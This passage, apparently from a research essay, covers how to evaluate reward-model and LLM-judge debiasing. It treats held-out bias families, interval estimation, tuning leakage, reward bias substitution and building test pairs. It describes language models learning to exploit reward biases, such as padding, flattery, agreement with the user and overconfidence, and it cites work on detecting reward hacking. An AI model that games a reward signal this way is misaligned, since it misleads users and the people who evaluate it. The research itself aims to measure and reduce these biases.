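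A debiased judge might have a BSR of 15% on bias families in the development data and 27% on a family outside it, compared with 30% for the control. A paper with only the in-family column would report a 15-point reduction without showing that 12 of those points depend on the developer having known about the bias.

Position, the worst family, gets slightly worse. With 400 originally correct verdicts and a BSR of about 25%, the sampling error is around 2 points, so a change of −1 could easily be noise. Negative gains are still quite possible. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports lower accuracy for paragraph breaks even though the method was tuned for them, and Zhang and colleagues found a stronger preference for lists in a reward model debiased for other features.

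For the method that subtracts a direction, it is easy to see how this can happen. Take the length direction p and the scoring weights w from the previous section. If turning a paragraph into a list shifts the activation by q, the list's advantage is w·q before the length correction and

w·q − (p·q)(w·p)

after it. Say w·q is 0.8 and w·p is 0.5. If lists and length overlap in the network, with p·q = 0.6, the advantage shrinks to 0.5. If p·q is zero, nothing changes. If p·q is −0.6, perhaps because lists tend to look concise, the advantage grows to 1.1, and the length correction has made the list bias worse. The held-out gain of this method depends entirely on such overlaps, which its developers didn't choose.

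### How far to trust five numbers

The mean held-out gain in the example is 3 points, averaged over five values between −1 and 6. Their standard deviation is 2.9, so the standard error is 2.9/√5, or 1.3. Multiplying this by 2.78, the t-value for four degrees of freedom, gives a margin of 3.6. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6, so we can't rule out that the method does nothing for new families. With the same mean and standard deviation, seven families would be just enough for the interval to exclude zero.

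That interval is for the average over many families like these five. A developer about to release a judge may care more about the next bias that turns up, and the result for one family varies more than an average does. The prediction interval for a single new family runs from about −5.9 to 11.9.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the five gains as independent. Any two folds share three of their four development families, and each fold's test family is a development family in every other fold. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every data distribution, and that formulas that ignore the overlap can grossly underestimate it. The theorem is about ordinary cross-validation, where the folds are random groups of examples, but the overlap is at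 least as serious here.

Suppose the sycophancy pairs happen to be unusually well written and help the judge with everything. They enter four of the five folds and raise four of the gains together. The t-interval uses only the scatter of the gains around their own mean, and a rise that most of them share hardly shows up there. If every two gains have a correlation ρ, the usual estimate of the variance of the mean is too small by a factor of

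(1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ).

With K = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.25, so the interval should be 1.5 times as wide, from about −2.4 to 8.4. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, because the true value can't be estimated from five gains in a single run.

Repeating the study accounts for luck in training, but it doesn't add bias families, so the uncertainty about a sixth family remains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their whole experiment three times, drawing new settings, initial weights and data splits each time, to check whether one method had beaten another only because its search was lucky. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in transcripts, includes a case study with only one fold, one withheld data source and one random seed. The detector's AUROC on the withheld source rose by 0.018. According to the paper, establishing a general advantage would take more seeds and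 more held-out sources, which seems right for a change that small.

### Tuning inside the fold

Nearly every debiasing method has settings to choose, such as the number of neurons to hold fixed or the proportion of biased pairs in the training data. A developer who tries ten settings and keeps the one that scores best on the withheld family has used that family to develop the method, even if it was never in the training data.

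Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much this can matter. One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits with added colour, and the link between image and label changes across domains. It is probably their closest analogue to a reward model bias, since a classifier that relies on colour will fail when the link changes. Invariant risk minimization, one of the specialised algorithms, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains of Colored MNIST.

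| How the settings were chosen | Plain training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Examples from the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A researcher would report an advantage of nearly 12 points after tuning on the hidden domain, but no advantage otherwise. The researchers had allowed only 20 evaluations on the hidden domain, one for each setting. The good model was among the 20, but nobody could have identified it without data from that domain. The researchers conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, which is why tuning belongs in step 2 of the procedure.

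One such rule repeats the leave-one-bias-out procedure inside each fold. Suppose length is the withheld family. The developer sets aside one of the other four, such as lists, trains on the remaining three with each of the ten settings, and tests on lists. Doing this for all four families takes 40 fits. The developer picks the setting with the best average, refits on all four families, and only then tests on length. Withholding each of the five families in turn takes 200 fits and 5 refits, and the all-families model and the control also need tuning.

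Half of the 200 fits are duplicates, because a model trained without length and lists is the same whichever of the two is the outer family. A developer who stores each model and tests it on both missing families needs only 100 distinct fits, and still chooses the settings for length without using a length score. Those 100 fits take almost no compute for a method that subtracts a direction, but they could take more than the rest of the project for one that retrains an 8-billion-parameter reward model each time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, though their image classifiers were small by comparison.

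Tuning on new examples of the four development families takes less compute, with 10 fits per fold and 50 in all. This rule did better than the inner loop on the image datasets, even though it favours settings that suit the known families over settings that transfer. Plain training averaged 67.0% on hidden domains when the researchers chose settings this way and 63.8% when they used the inner loop. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, where the inner loop's choices reached only 34.2%. Without that dataset the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%, but it is the one that most resembles debiasing. The inner loop may have done worst there because its trial models see one domain fewer than the final model, and a setting that suits three families may not suit four. Neither rule is clearly right for bias families, but a developer should commit to one before seeing any held-out result.

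### Other ways to withhold a family

Researchers can also withhold families in ways that use less compute or are stricter. The comparison below assumes five families and excludes tuning and the control.

| Design | Families in development | Families in the test | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Train on one, test on the rest | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave out a category | All outside the category | All inside it | One per category |
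| Name no family | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Training on one family and testing on the rest gives 20 held-out gains from five models, which form a grid showing which family helps which. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) used this design with sycophancy, length and the gaming of coding tasks. The grid can reveal one-way effects, such as a length correction that reduces list bias when a list correction has no effect on length bias. These gains probably underestimate what a developer should expect in practice, because developers train on many biases at once, and a judge may need several examples of irrelevant features before it learns to ignore such features in general.

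Leaving out a whole category is stricter than leaving out a single bias, because it also removes the most similar biases from training. The four categories of Zhou and colleagues vary widely in size. Withholding superficial quality removes seven of the twelve bias types, while withholding presentation removes only position. Only the superficial quality and diversity types apply to a reward model, so the design would have just two folds. One would train on gender and race and test on the seven superficial quality biases, and the other would do the reverse. This would be a severe test, but two folds are too few for a useful estimate of the variance.

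Some methods don't name any bias family, so every listed family is held out from the start. Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, is one example. A language model lists the attributes that would make for a good answer to a particular question, then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, Crome attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so their differences in length, layout or tone shouldn't count, and nobody has to specify those differences.

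*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also uses no labels for irrelevant features, and compares its method with others designed around a known bias. The comparison is useful because the results of those other methods give a rough in-family figure for the same test.

Testing a single model on every family takes much less compute than training a model for each fold. But people tend to tune such a model on public benchmarks, many of which test for length and formatting biases, and a family that affects the tuning is no longer held out. The design also can't be used with the four methods in the previous section, because a developer has to specify each bias for them in advance.

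### Whether listed families can stand in for unlisted ones

Averaging over withheld families makes sense only if those families resemble the biases a developer is worried about. For images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state the assumption that training and test domains come from the same "meta-distribution", a distribution over domains. For biases, the listed and unlisted families would have to come from the same pool, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Biases are listed because somebody noticed them, and some, such as length, are much easier to notice than others. A bias that has escaped attention for years is probably subtler and harder to separate from quality, more like sycophancy than like length. Fein and colleagues suggest that some biases resist simple corrections because irrelevant features correlate with quality and with each other, so a correction along one axis tends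 to redirect the bias. If unlisted biases are mostly of this kind, a mean held-out gain of 3 points on listed families overestimates the gain on unlisted ones.

Tools that search for biases without starting from a list have found some that resemble known ones and some that don't. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six candidate biases from 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Redundant elaboration resembles length, and polished or prestigious language resembles Zhou and colleagues' beauty and authority types, but a preference for quantified uncertainty doesn't clearly fit any of the twelve. *BiasScope* found that Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, favours answers that merely seem precise, which is nearly the same as concreteness. It also found a tendency to dwell on a question's ethical implications at the expense of a direct answer, which isn't on the usual lists.

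*UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that separate preferred from rejected responses. It recovered length and formatting, and also found a teacherly opening in maths answers and apologetic refusals in the safety section. The search covered the preference data and not any reward model, and an apologetic refusal of a dangerous request may well deserve to be preferred. Even so, all three searches suggest that some newly found biases are related to listed ones and some are not. The share of related biases may be inflated, since a language model asked to describe a bias will tend to give one that already has a name.

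The objection that a withheld family may resemble the others weakens good results more than bad ones. If a method developed on four bias families keeps only 20% of its effect on a fifth, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a less familiar bias, and even less reason if the fifth family resembles the first four. If it keeps 80%, the result is much harder to interpret, because the similarity between the families might explain it.

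A developer can also test the assumption afterwards. They could freeze a method, record its held-out gains on the listed families, then run a discovery tool and treat whatever it finds as new test families. If the gains on the new families were close to the recorded ones, the listed families would have been reasonable stand-ins. Such tools exist. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extracted features that predict judges' preferences from more than 27,000 response pairs without a predefined list of biases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that only time can tell whether such assumptions were a good choice, but this test gives an earlier indication.

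A developer may still prefer to find new biases and fix them one at a time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point against their own field, that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. Because their held-out scores were poor, Meredig and colleagues similarly recommend using a model to choose the next experiment rather than to screen every candidate in one pass. They cite earlier work in which repeatedly testing the materials with the model's most uncertain predictions led to the cuprates in fewer experiments than an unguided search.

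But they could make that decision because they had the held-out scores. The same holds for debiasing. A developer who learns that retention is near zero should expect each undiscovered bias to reach users at full strength, and should spend money on finding biases before release. If retention were 80%, and biases discovered later confirmed that figure, the developer could search less.

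## The case that fixed test pairs cannot show a bias is gone

Retention compares BSRs, and every BSR comes from response pairs written before the test. A language model trained on a reward model's scores writes new responses and shifts towards whatever scores well, so its responses may end up looking nothing like the test pairs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can pass every test on fixed pairs while the language model replaces the corrected bias with another. They call this reward bias substitution. If they are right, leave-one-bias-out cross-validation on fixed pairs can miss the new bias, just like the in-family tests it is meant to improve on.

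### What the test pairs leave out

The argument depends on the difference between two distributions. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test a reward model, such as the pairs in JudgeBiasBench. The policy-induced distribution is what the policy, the language model being trained, writes after it has been optimised against that reward model. Correcting the reward model changes the policy-induced distribution but not the audit distribution.

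Training usually balances the score against a penalty for straying from the starting model. For a score r, the best possible balance gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a response that scores 2 points more than an equally likely rival ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely. A response that the starting model never writes keeps a probability of zero however well it scores, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the reward model.

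Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the language model trained on the original scores with the one trained on the corrected scores. They check how average true quality changed and whether the average of any other irrelevant feature changed.

| True quality | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
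| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A feature is irrelevant here if it gives no information about true quality once you know the other features. Length is often relevant by this definition, because longer answers can contain more. When it is, a shift in length doesn't count as substitution, so the scheme will miss some cases.

Researchers in image classification encountered a similar problem earlier. Image classifiers learn shortcuts, such as an object's typical background, that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the field still lacks a theory of when this happens. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious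 Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that tests on known shortcuts mainly confirm that a model avoids those shortcuts.

In the image case, the classifier itself changes, and test images containing the second shortcut can reveal the change. But reward bias substitution can happen even if the reward model rewards confidence exactly as much after a length correction as before. In that case, only the language model's behaviour changes, which fixed test pairs don't measure.

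### Four outcomes with the same test scores

In their central theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that even when the reward model, the correction, the true measure of quality and the audit set are all fixed, training can end in success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting model. Every score computed on the audit set, including ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and the BSR, is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every audit response.

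A small example with two irrelevant features, length and confidence, shows how the proof works. Measure length, confidence and accuracy in standard deviations from the starting model's average. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model pays one point per unit of each:

r = length + confidence + accuracy.

The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence + accuracy. If the three features are normally distributed, the equation for π shows that a reward of one point per unit of length shifts the average of every feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing that reward undoes the shift:

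change in confidence = −corr(length, confidence)/β

change in accuracy = −corr(length, accuracy)/β.

The correlations are those in the starting model's own responses. The table takes β = 1 and assumes that confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
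| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's confident answers tend to be short, perhaps because hedging adds words, and its accurate answers tend to be long. Once the correction removes the reward for length, the model's answers become shorter, more confident and less accurate. A tester with a fixed set of pairs sees the same reward model and the same correction in every row.

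The published proof uses this construction with slightly different numbers and one different sign. In its substitution case, the two irrelevant features are positively correlated, so they fall together. This still counts as substitution because the definition includes any change in another irrelevant feature, even a welcome one.

The normal distributions and the linear reward are used to get exact formulas. The framework also assumes that training reaches the best possible balance, that scores are bounded, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption is doubtful for some features, since a five-word answer can't contain thirty exclamation marks.

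A more practical limit on this argument is that it applies only when the audit responses come from somewhere other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and β is known, a tester can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would produce. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

The theorem is almost obvious from the example, because the audit doesn't use the starting model and so can't detect anything that depends on it. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and test scores may still be informative in most cases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels and optimised a language model against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N selection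 and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy on fixed pairs was therefore a fairly good predictor of the outcome, but not good enough to certify any single correction.

Fixed tests can also miss a change in the scale of the scores. The BSR depends only on which response scores higher, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. In the equation for π, however, halving r has the same effect as doubling β, so training changes the language model less. A correction can easily change the scale by accident, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scores' standard deviation before and after the correction.

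A companion theorem shows that measuring the responses of both trained language models is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is true almost by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. But these measurements require the true quality of the responses and a complete list of irrelevant features, and no developer has either.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0 (the control), 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting for 600 steps.

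| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

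The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. But accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points, and the model's stated confidence predicted less well which answers were right. The penalty is the likely cause, since the control stayed close to the untrained model. A sycophancy test, which measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, showed no significant change.

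Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, with confidence taking the place of length. Reward models are known to score confident answers higher, and a length penalty discourages hedging, which would lower those scores. The label fits their definition, but higher confidence explains little of the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The result could just as reasonably be called an overcorrection with a small rise in confidence.

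The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8, and the experiment covers one reward model, one language model and one training dataset. The researchers didn't measure refusals, which a grader would presumably mark as wrong. They set λ by hand instead of estimating how strongly the reward model favoured length, so a fixed test for length bias might well have flagged the larger penalty as excessive. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do damage that a length measurement doesn't reveal, but it is weaker evidence that no set of fixed pairs would have given a warning.

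### Length bias under best-of-N selection

The other main experiment re-examines post-hoc reward calibration, a length correction published by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025). The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length across a whole dataset and subtracts it from the scores. As mentioned earlier, this rival correction nearly removed the pooled correlation between length and reward.

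The curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose essay prompts get 400-word answers that score around 6, factual prompts get 50-word answers that score around 2, and length makes no difference within either group. The pooled curve rises by 4 points over 350 words. Subtracting it from the scores puts a 450-word essay about 1.1 points behind an equally good 350-word one, so the correction creates a bias against longer answers.

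Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one each reward model scored highest. They fitted the calibration on separate prompts. The table gives the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward before and after calibration. The last column shows how often the calibrated model's choice beat the original model's choice in a length-adjusted comparison.

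| Reward model | AlpacaEval prompts | GSM8K maths questions | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

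On AlpacaEval, three of the four recent reward models (all but DeBERTa) ended with a larger length bias than they started with, now in favour of short answers. On the maths questions, all four ended with a larger bias, in favour of long answers. Quality mostly changed little. Win rates stayed within 2 points of even, and the clearest loss was in AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on the maths questions, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

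This is a good argument against pooled correlations, but it doesn't demonstrate the theorem. The 64 candidates are a fixed set, and the within-prompt correlation is a score computed on them, so a developer could have found the problem without training or selecting anything.

A result for the rival method is closer to what the theorem describes. The linear probe of Fein and colleagues moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the responses chosen after that correction won only 46.2% of comparisons, the lowest win rate for either method. For the other four reward models, the probe's win rate was between 51.5% and 54.4%. The two papers share several authors, so reporting this result is to their credit. The evidence is still limited, because the length-adjusted win rate can itself shift with length and nobody measured which other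 features changed.

Almost no published work includes measurements of that kind. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on mitigating bias in preference learning, none of which provides enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, counting the new tests of the calibration and the probe. Twelve others report that the language model's responses improved but don't track a stated list of other irrelevant features, and the remaining 13 don't measure the change in quality after optimisation.

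### A withheld family is still an audit score

Withholding a family changes what the developer knows during development but not where the test responses come from. Lamparth and colleagues state that their theorem still holds when features or held-out splits are added to a fixed test, so a leave-one-bias-out study on fixed pairs can't distinguish the four outcomes either.

If a method developed without length data lowers the BSR on length by 6 points, the judge is still harder to fool with padded answers. This held-out gain does not show whether a language model trained on the judge's scores will write better answers. That may not matter if nobody optimises the graded work against the judge's verdicts, and well-chosen fixed pairs may then resemble the judge's actual use closely enough.

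When optimisation does matter, a developer can start by scoring the model from each fold on every family, including those used in development. Five families and five folds give 25 BSRs to compare with the control's. This is worth doing because many debiasing methods change the reward model's other preferences, and fixed pairs can detect that, as Zhang and colleagues' list pairs did for OffsetBias. But the full grid would miss the case in the third row of the example, where the reward model's preference for confidence never changes.

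### Adding optimisation to a fold

To catch that case, the developer has to look at optimised responses. Best-of-N selection is the way to do this that takes the least compute. The developer samples 64 responses to each of 500 prompts from a starting model, scores them with both the fold's reward model and the bias-agnostic control, and keeps each model's top-scoring response to every prompt. Comparing the two sets on average length, use of lists, stated confidence, agreement with the user, and accuracy on questions with known answers shows what the correction changed. An AI judge is a poor substitute for known answers if it shares the reward model's biases.

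Every fold can reuse the same 32,000 responses, so most of the added compute goes to scoring them. One pass of training on 6,000 pairs processes 12,000 responses, each taking roughly three times as much compute as scoring a response. Scoring all 32,000 therefore takes about as much compute as one pass of training, and the extension roughly doubles the compute for a fold that retrains its reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting models from different lineages, which at least doubles the sampling and scoring.

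Best-of-64 selection applies only mild pressure. If the starting model writes some high-scoring kind of nonsense once in 10,000 responses, it will turn up for about 3 of the 500 prompts and barely move the averages. Reinforcement learning could make it the usual answer. A short training run is a better test but takes much more compute. Five folds, an all-families model and a control make seven reward models, so four runs for each would be 28 runs, or 56 with two starting models. A reasonable compromise is to use best-of-N in every fold and do training runs only for the control and the all-families model, which is the one the developer would release.

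The rule against adjusting the method after seeing a held-out result also applies to the selected responses. Testing four features in each of five folds makes 20 comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold about one will look like substitution by chance, even if none has occurred.

Some biases, such as position bias, leave nothing in a response for a language model to imitate, so testing for them still requires fixed pairs. Averages can also hide a change. If a language model becomes more confident when wrong and less confident when right, its mean confidence may stay the same, so it is worth reporting the AUROC as well.

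The more serious gap is that the test misses any feature nobody thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues write that such a test can support at most "no substitution within the measured panel". Developers can extend the panel by running a bias-discovery tool on the selected responses, where a substituted bias would appear, to compare the fold's selections with the control's.

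## How biases are divided into folds

Before running any fold, a developer has to decide which biases to group into one family. A method will look better on a withheld bias if its development data still contain a closely related bias, so the grouping can affect the results as much as the method does.

Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite sources, whether or not the sources exist. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a response that cites an invented reference work to show that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They list it separately from assertiveness, where the same false claim opens with "Undoubtedly", and from concreteness, where the claim comes with a precise but wrong difference between the two numbers. Withholding authority alone is a fairly easy test, because training on assertiveness and concreteness already teaches a reward model to penalize answers that only sound well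 founded.

### Types, groups and categories

A developer could build folds from JudgeBiasBench's twelve bias types, its four categories, or groups of intermediate size. The middle row of the table uses one possible set of six groups: signs of credibility (authority, assertiveness, concreteness and bandwagon), warmth (sycophancy and sentiment), identity (gender and race), order (position and superficial reflection), length, and beauty.

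| Folds built from | Folds for an AI judge | Folds for a reward model | Reward model's development data in the fold that tests authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 12 | 9 | All eight other types, including assertiveness and concreteness |
| Groups | 6 | 5 | Length, beauty, sycophancy, sentiment, gender, race |
| Categories | 4 | 2 | Gender, race |

The right level depends on which biases the developer is worried about. Folds built from types are a reasonable test when the concern is that a language model will find a new variant of a known trick, such as quoting imaginary experts instead of imaginary books. They are much too easy a test for a kind of bias nobody has described, and the result will overstate how well the method transfers.

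Even holding out a whole category can be a less strict test than it looks, because the categories group biases by where the feature appears, not by what the judge responds to. Bandwagon bias is in the context category because the claim that 90% of people prefer an answer appears outside the answer, while authority bias is in the superficial quality category because the citation appears inside it. Both features present someone else's endorsement of the answer, so an AI judge tested on the whole superficial quality category could still have trained on bandwagon bias, which is very similar to authority bias.

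Other lists divide biases differently. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) sorted the mistakes of AI judges into six types. Their concreteness type includes citations of authoritative sources, so withholding "concreteness" removes citations from development under their list but not under JudgeBiasBench's. They also include "familiar knowledge bias", a preference for an answer that states a well-known fact or idiom over one that follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues count this as an error, not a bias. Held-out results from the two lists would not be comparable, even if both studies followed the same protocol.

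A developer can measure how much the choice matters by testing the same bias, such as authority, at two levels. One reward model trains on all eight other types, and another trains on the same number of pairs from only six, leaving out authority's close relatives, assertiveness and concreteness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the BSR on authority is 30% for the control, 16% for the first model and 25% for the second. The held-out gain is then 14 points with the close relatives in development and 5 without them. Reporting both gains is more informative than choosing one.

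### A test for each family

The five recurring families need quite different tests, and two of them change meaning between an AI judge and a reward model.

| Family | Test for an AI judge | Test for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Rewrite answers to be longer or shorter | Same |
| List formatting | Turn prose into bullets and back | Same |
| Sycophancy | Add flattery to an answer, or an opinion to the prompt | Same |
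| Position | Swap the two answers | Move the correct option within a single text |
| Self-preference | Pair the judge's own answers with equally good ones | No direct equivalent |

**Length.** JudgeBiasBench shortens the better response and pads the worse one. This catches a judge that favours long answers but misses one that penalises them, because that judge picks the better response for being shorter and scores a BSR near zero. Several recent reward models do penalise length, so a length fold also needs pairs in which the better answer is longer. Fein and colleagues cover this with their verbose correct answers. They require only that length not affect the score when correctness stays the same, which is a clear standard for maths. It is less clear for open questions, such as how to prepare for a job interview, because no one can say exactly where useful detail ends and padding begins.

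List formatting is easy to edit, since the same sentences can appear as a paragraph or as bullets, but the bias may exist only for some prompts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* measured how much Skywork-Llama-8B's score changed when other language models added a list to an answer. The average change was 0.02 ± 0.14 points on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but 2.30 points on 64 requests for everyday how-to guides. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.30-point gain gives the list version a 91% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. A fold built from the broad prompts would have almost no list bias to remove, so any method's held-out gain would be close to zero.

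Lists are most likely to improve a response when the prompt asks for a how-to guide. *RewardExplainer* treats a preference for clearly ordered steps as a sign of real quality. A list fold should therefore use prompts where the control shows a preference for lists but people who compare the two versions see no advantage in the list.

JudgeBiasBench defines sycophancy as covering both agreement with the user and flattery, but its procedure edits only the responses. If the user's message expresses no opinion, the rewriting model has nothing to agree with and can only add praise. Much of the set may therefore test flattery rather than agreement. Injection was also less reliable for sycophancy than for any other bias type, with the two human checkers finding the intended feature in 13 of 16 sampled pairs.

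Fein and colleagues test agreement instead, by putting a suggested answer in the user's message. A fold built this way needs both right and wrong suggestions, to show that a method hasn't just taught the reward model to contradict people. Flattery and agreement could easily be separate families, because flattery is close to sentiment bias in that both concern tone, while agreement depends on how the answer relates to the prompt.

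**Position.** To test an AI judge for position bias, JudgeBiasBench shows the better response first and then swaps the two. A judge that prefers the first answer is right before the swap and wrong after it, which raises its BSR. But a judge that prefers the second answer is wrong before the swap, so those pairs are excluded from the calculation and its BSR stays low however strong the preference. Counting every pair on which the verdict changes with the order, in either direction, would fix this.

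A reward model can only be tested on the order of options within a single text. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, and in a second test put it first or last in a comma-separated list. These tests are valid, but they measure a different bias from the one called position bias in AI judges, so position folds for the two aren't comparable. Park and colleagues left position out of their test set because it isn't tied to any particular pair of responses.

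**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. A small edit can't turn another model's answer into the judge's own, so a test needs answers from several language models. The answers need to be matched in quality, because otherwise a judge that picks its own 62% of the time may be biased or may have written better answers. JudgeBiasBench has no set for this family.

Questions with checkable answers make self-preference easier to measure, because a developer can restrict the test to pairs in which both answers are right. Correct answers still differ in clarity, but comparing judges can partly account for that. Suppose models A and B both answer the questions and judge the pairs. If A picks its own answers 62% of the time and B picks A's answers 48% of the time, the 14-point gap is their combined self-preference, provided they otherwise agree about quality. A third judge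 whose own answers aren't being compared can show how much of the gap comes from each model. If it picks A's answers 55% of the time, A and B each favour themselves by 7 points. Gains measured this way would be in a different unit from BSR, so the two shouldn't be averaged without some conversion.

For reward models, the nearest equivalent is the style preference that Fein and colleagues measured. For each response y and language model m they computed

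style score = s_m(y) − median of s(y) over the other models,

where s is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. A high score means that m finds the text more natural than the other models do. They then correlated this score with the reward, using ten language models and 4,800 responses. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that every model finds likely, but it doesn't match responses for quality. If the stronger language models in the panel find good answers more natural than the weaker ones do, even a perfectly fair reward model will show a correlation. The measure is useful for finding a possible bias, but a fold needs something that can tell bias from good judgement.

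### Rules for editing the pairs

Every rewritten pair should differ from the original only in the feature under test. Language models do most of this rewriting, and they tend to change other things too. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* uses rewriters from three different providers, on the reasoning that their accidental changes are less likely to coincide. *RewardExplainer* first has a language model find the short phrases that carry the feature, then asks for changes centred on those phrases. GPT-5-mini graded the quality of removals made this way at 9.32 out of 10, against 7.97 when a model was simply told to remove the feature. Additions scored 9.60 against 9.38, so removing a feature cleanly seems harder than adding one.

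A highly rated edit can still change more than the attribute it targets. In one example from *RewardExplainer*, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and a low-scoring answer rambles about wings before conceding that cattle can't naturally fly. An edit meant to make the answer more direct added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Some of that rise is surely deserved, since the new answer states the key fact more clearly.

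A developer therefore has to check that the better response is still better after the edit. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user writes "I want to argue with you", and a rewrite meant only to improve the worse answer's layout turned it into an informative guide to debating. Their check caught that pair. Human checkers looked at 16 of the beauty pairs that passed and found that the edit had changed which response was better in two.

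The check can also distort the test set. Zhou and colleagues discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini-2.5-Pro disagreed with the human ranking. They applied the same rule to the gender and race sets, where the edit only adds a short prefix such as "I am a woman" to the better response. This removed 173 of the 500 gender pairs and 203 of the 500 race pairs. The prefix is very unlikely to have reversed the quality of that many answers, although a judge might fairly mark it down as odd for an AI to write. Gemini probably disagreed with the human ranking of many of these pairs before the edit, in which case the check mostly removed difficult pairs.

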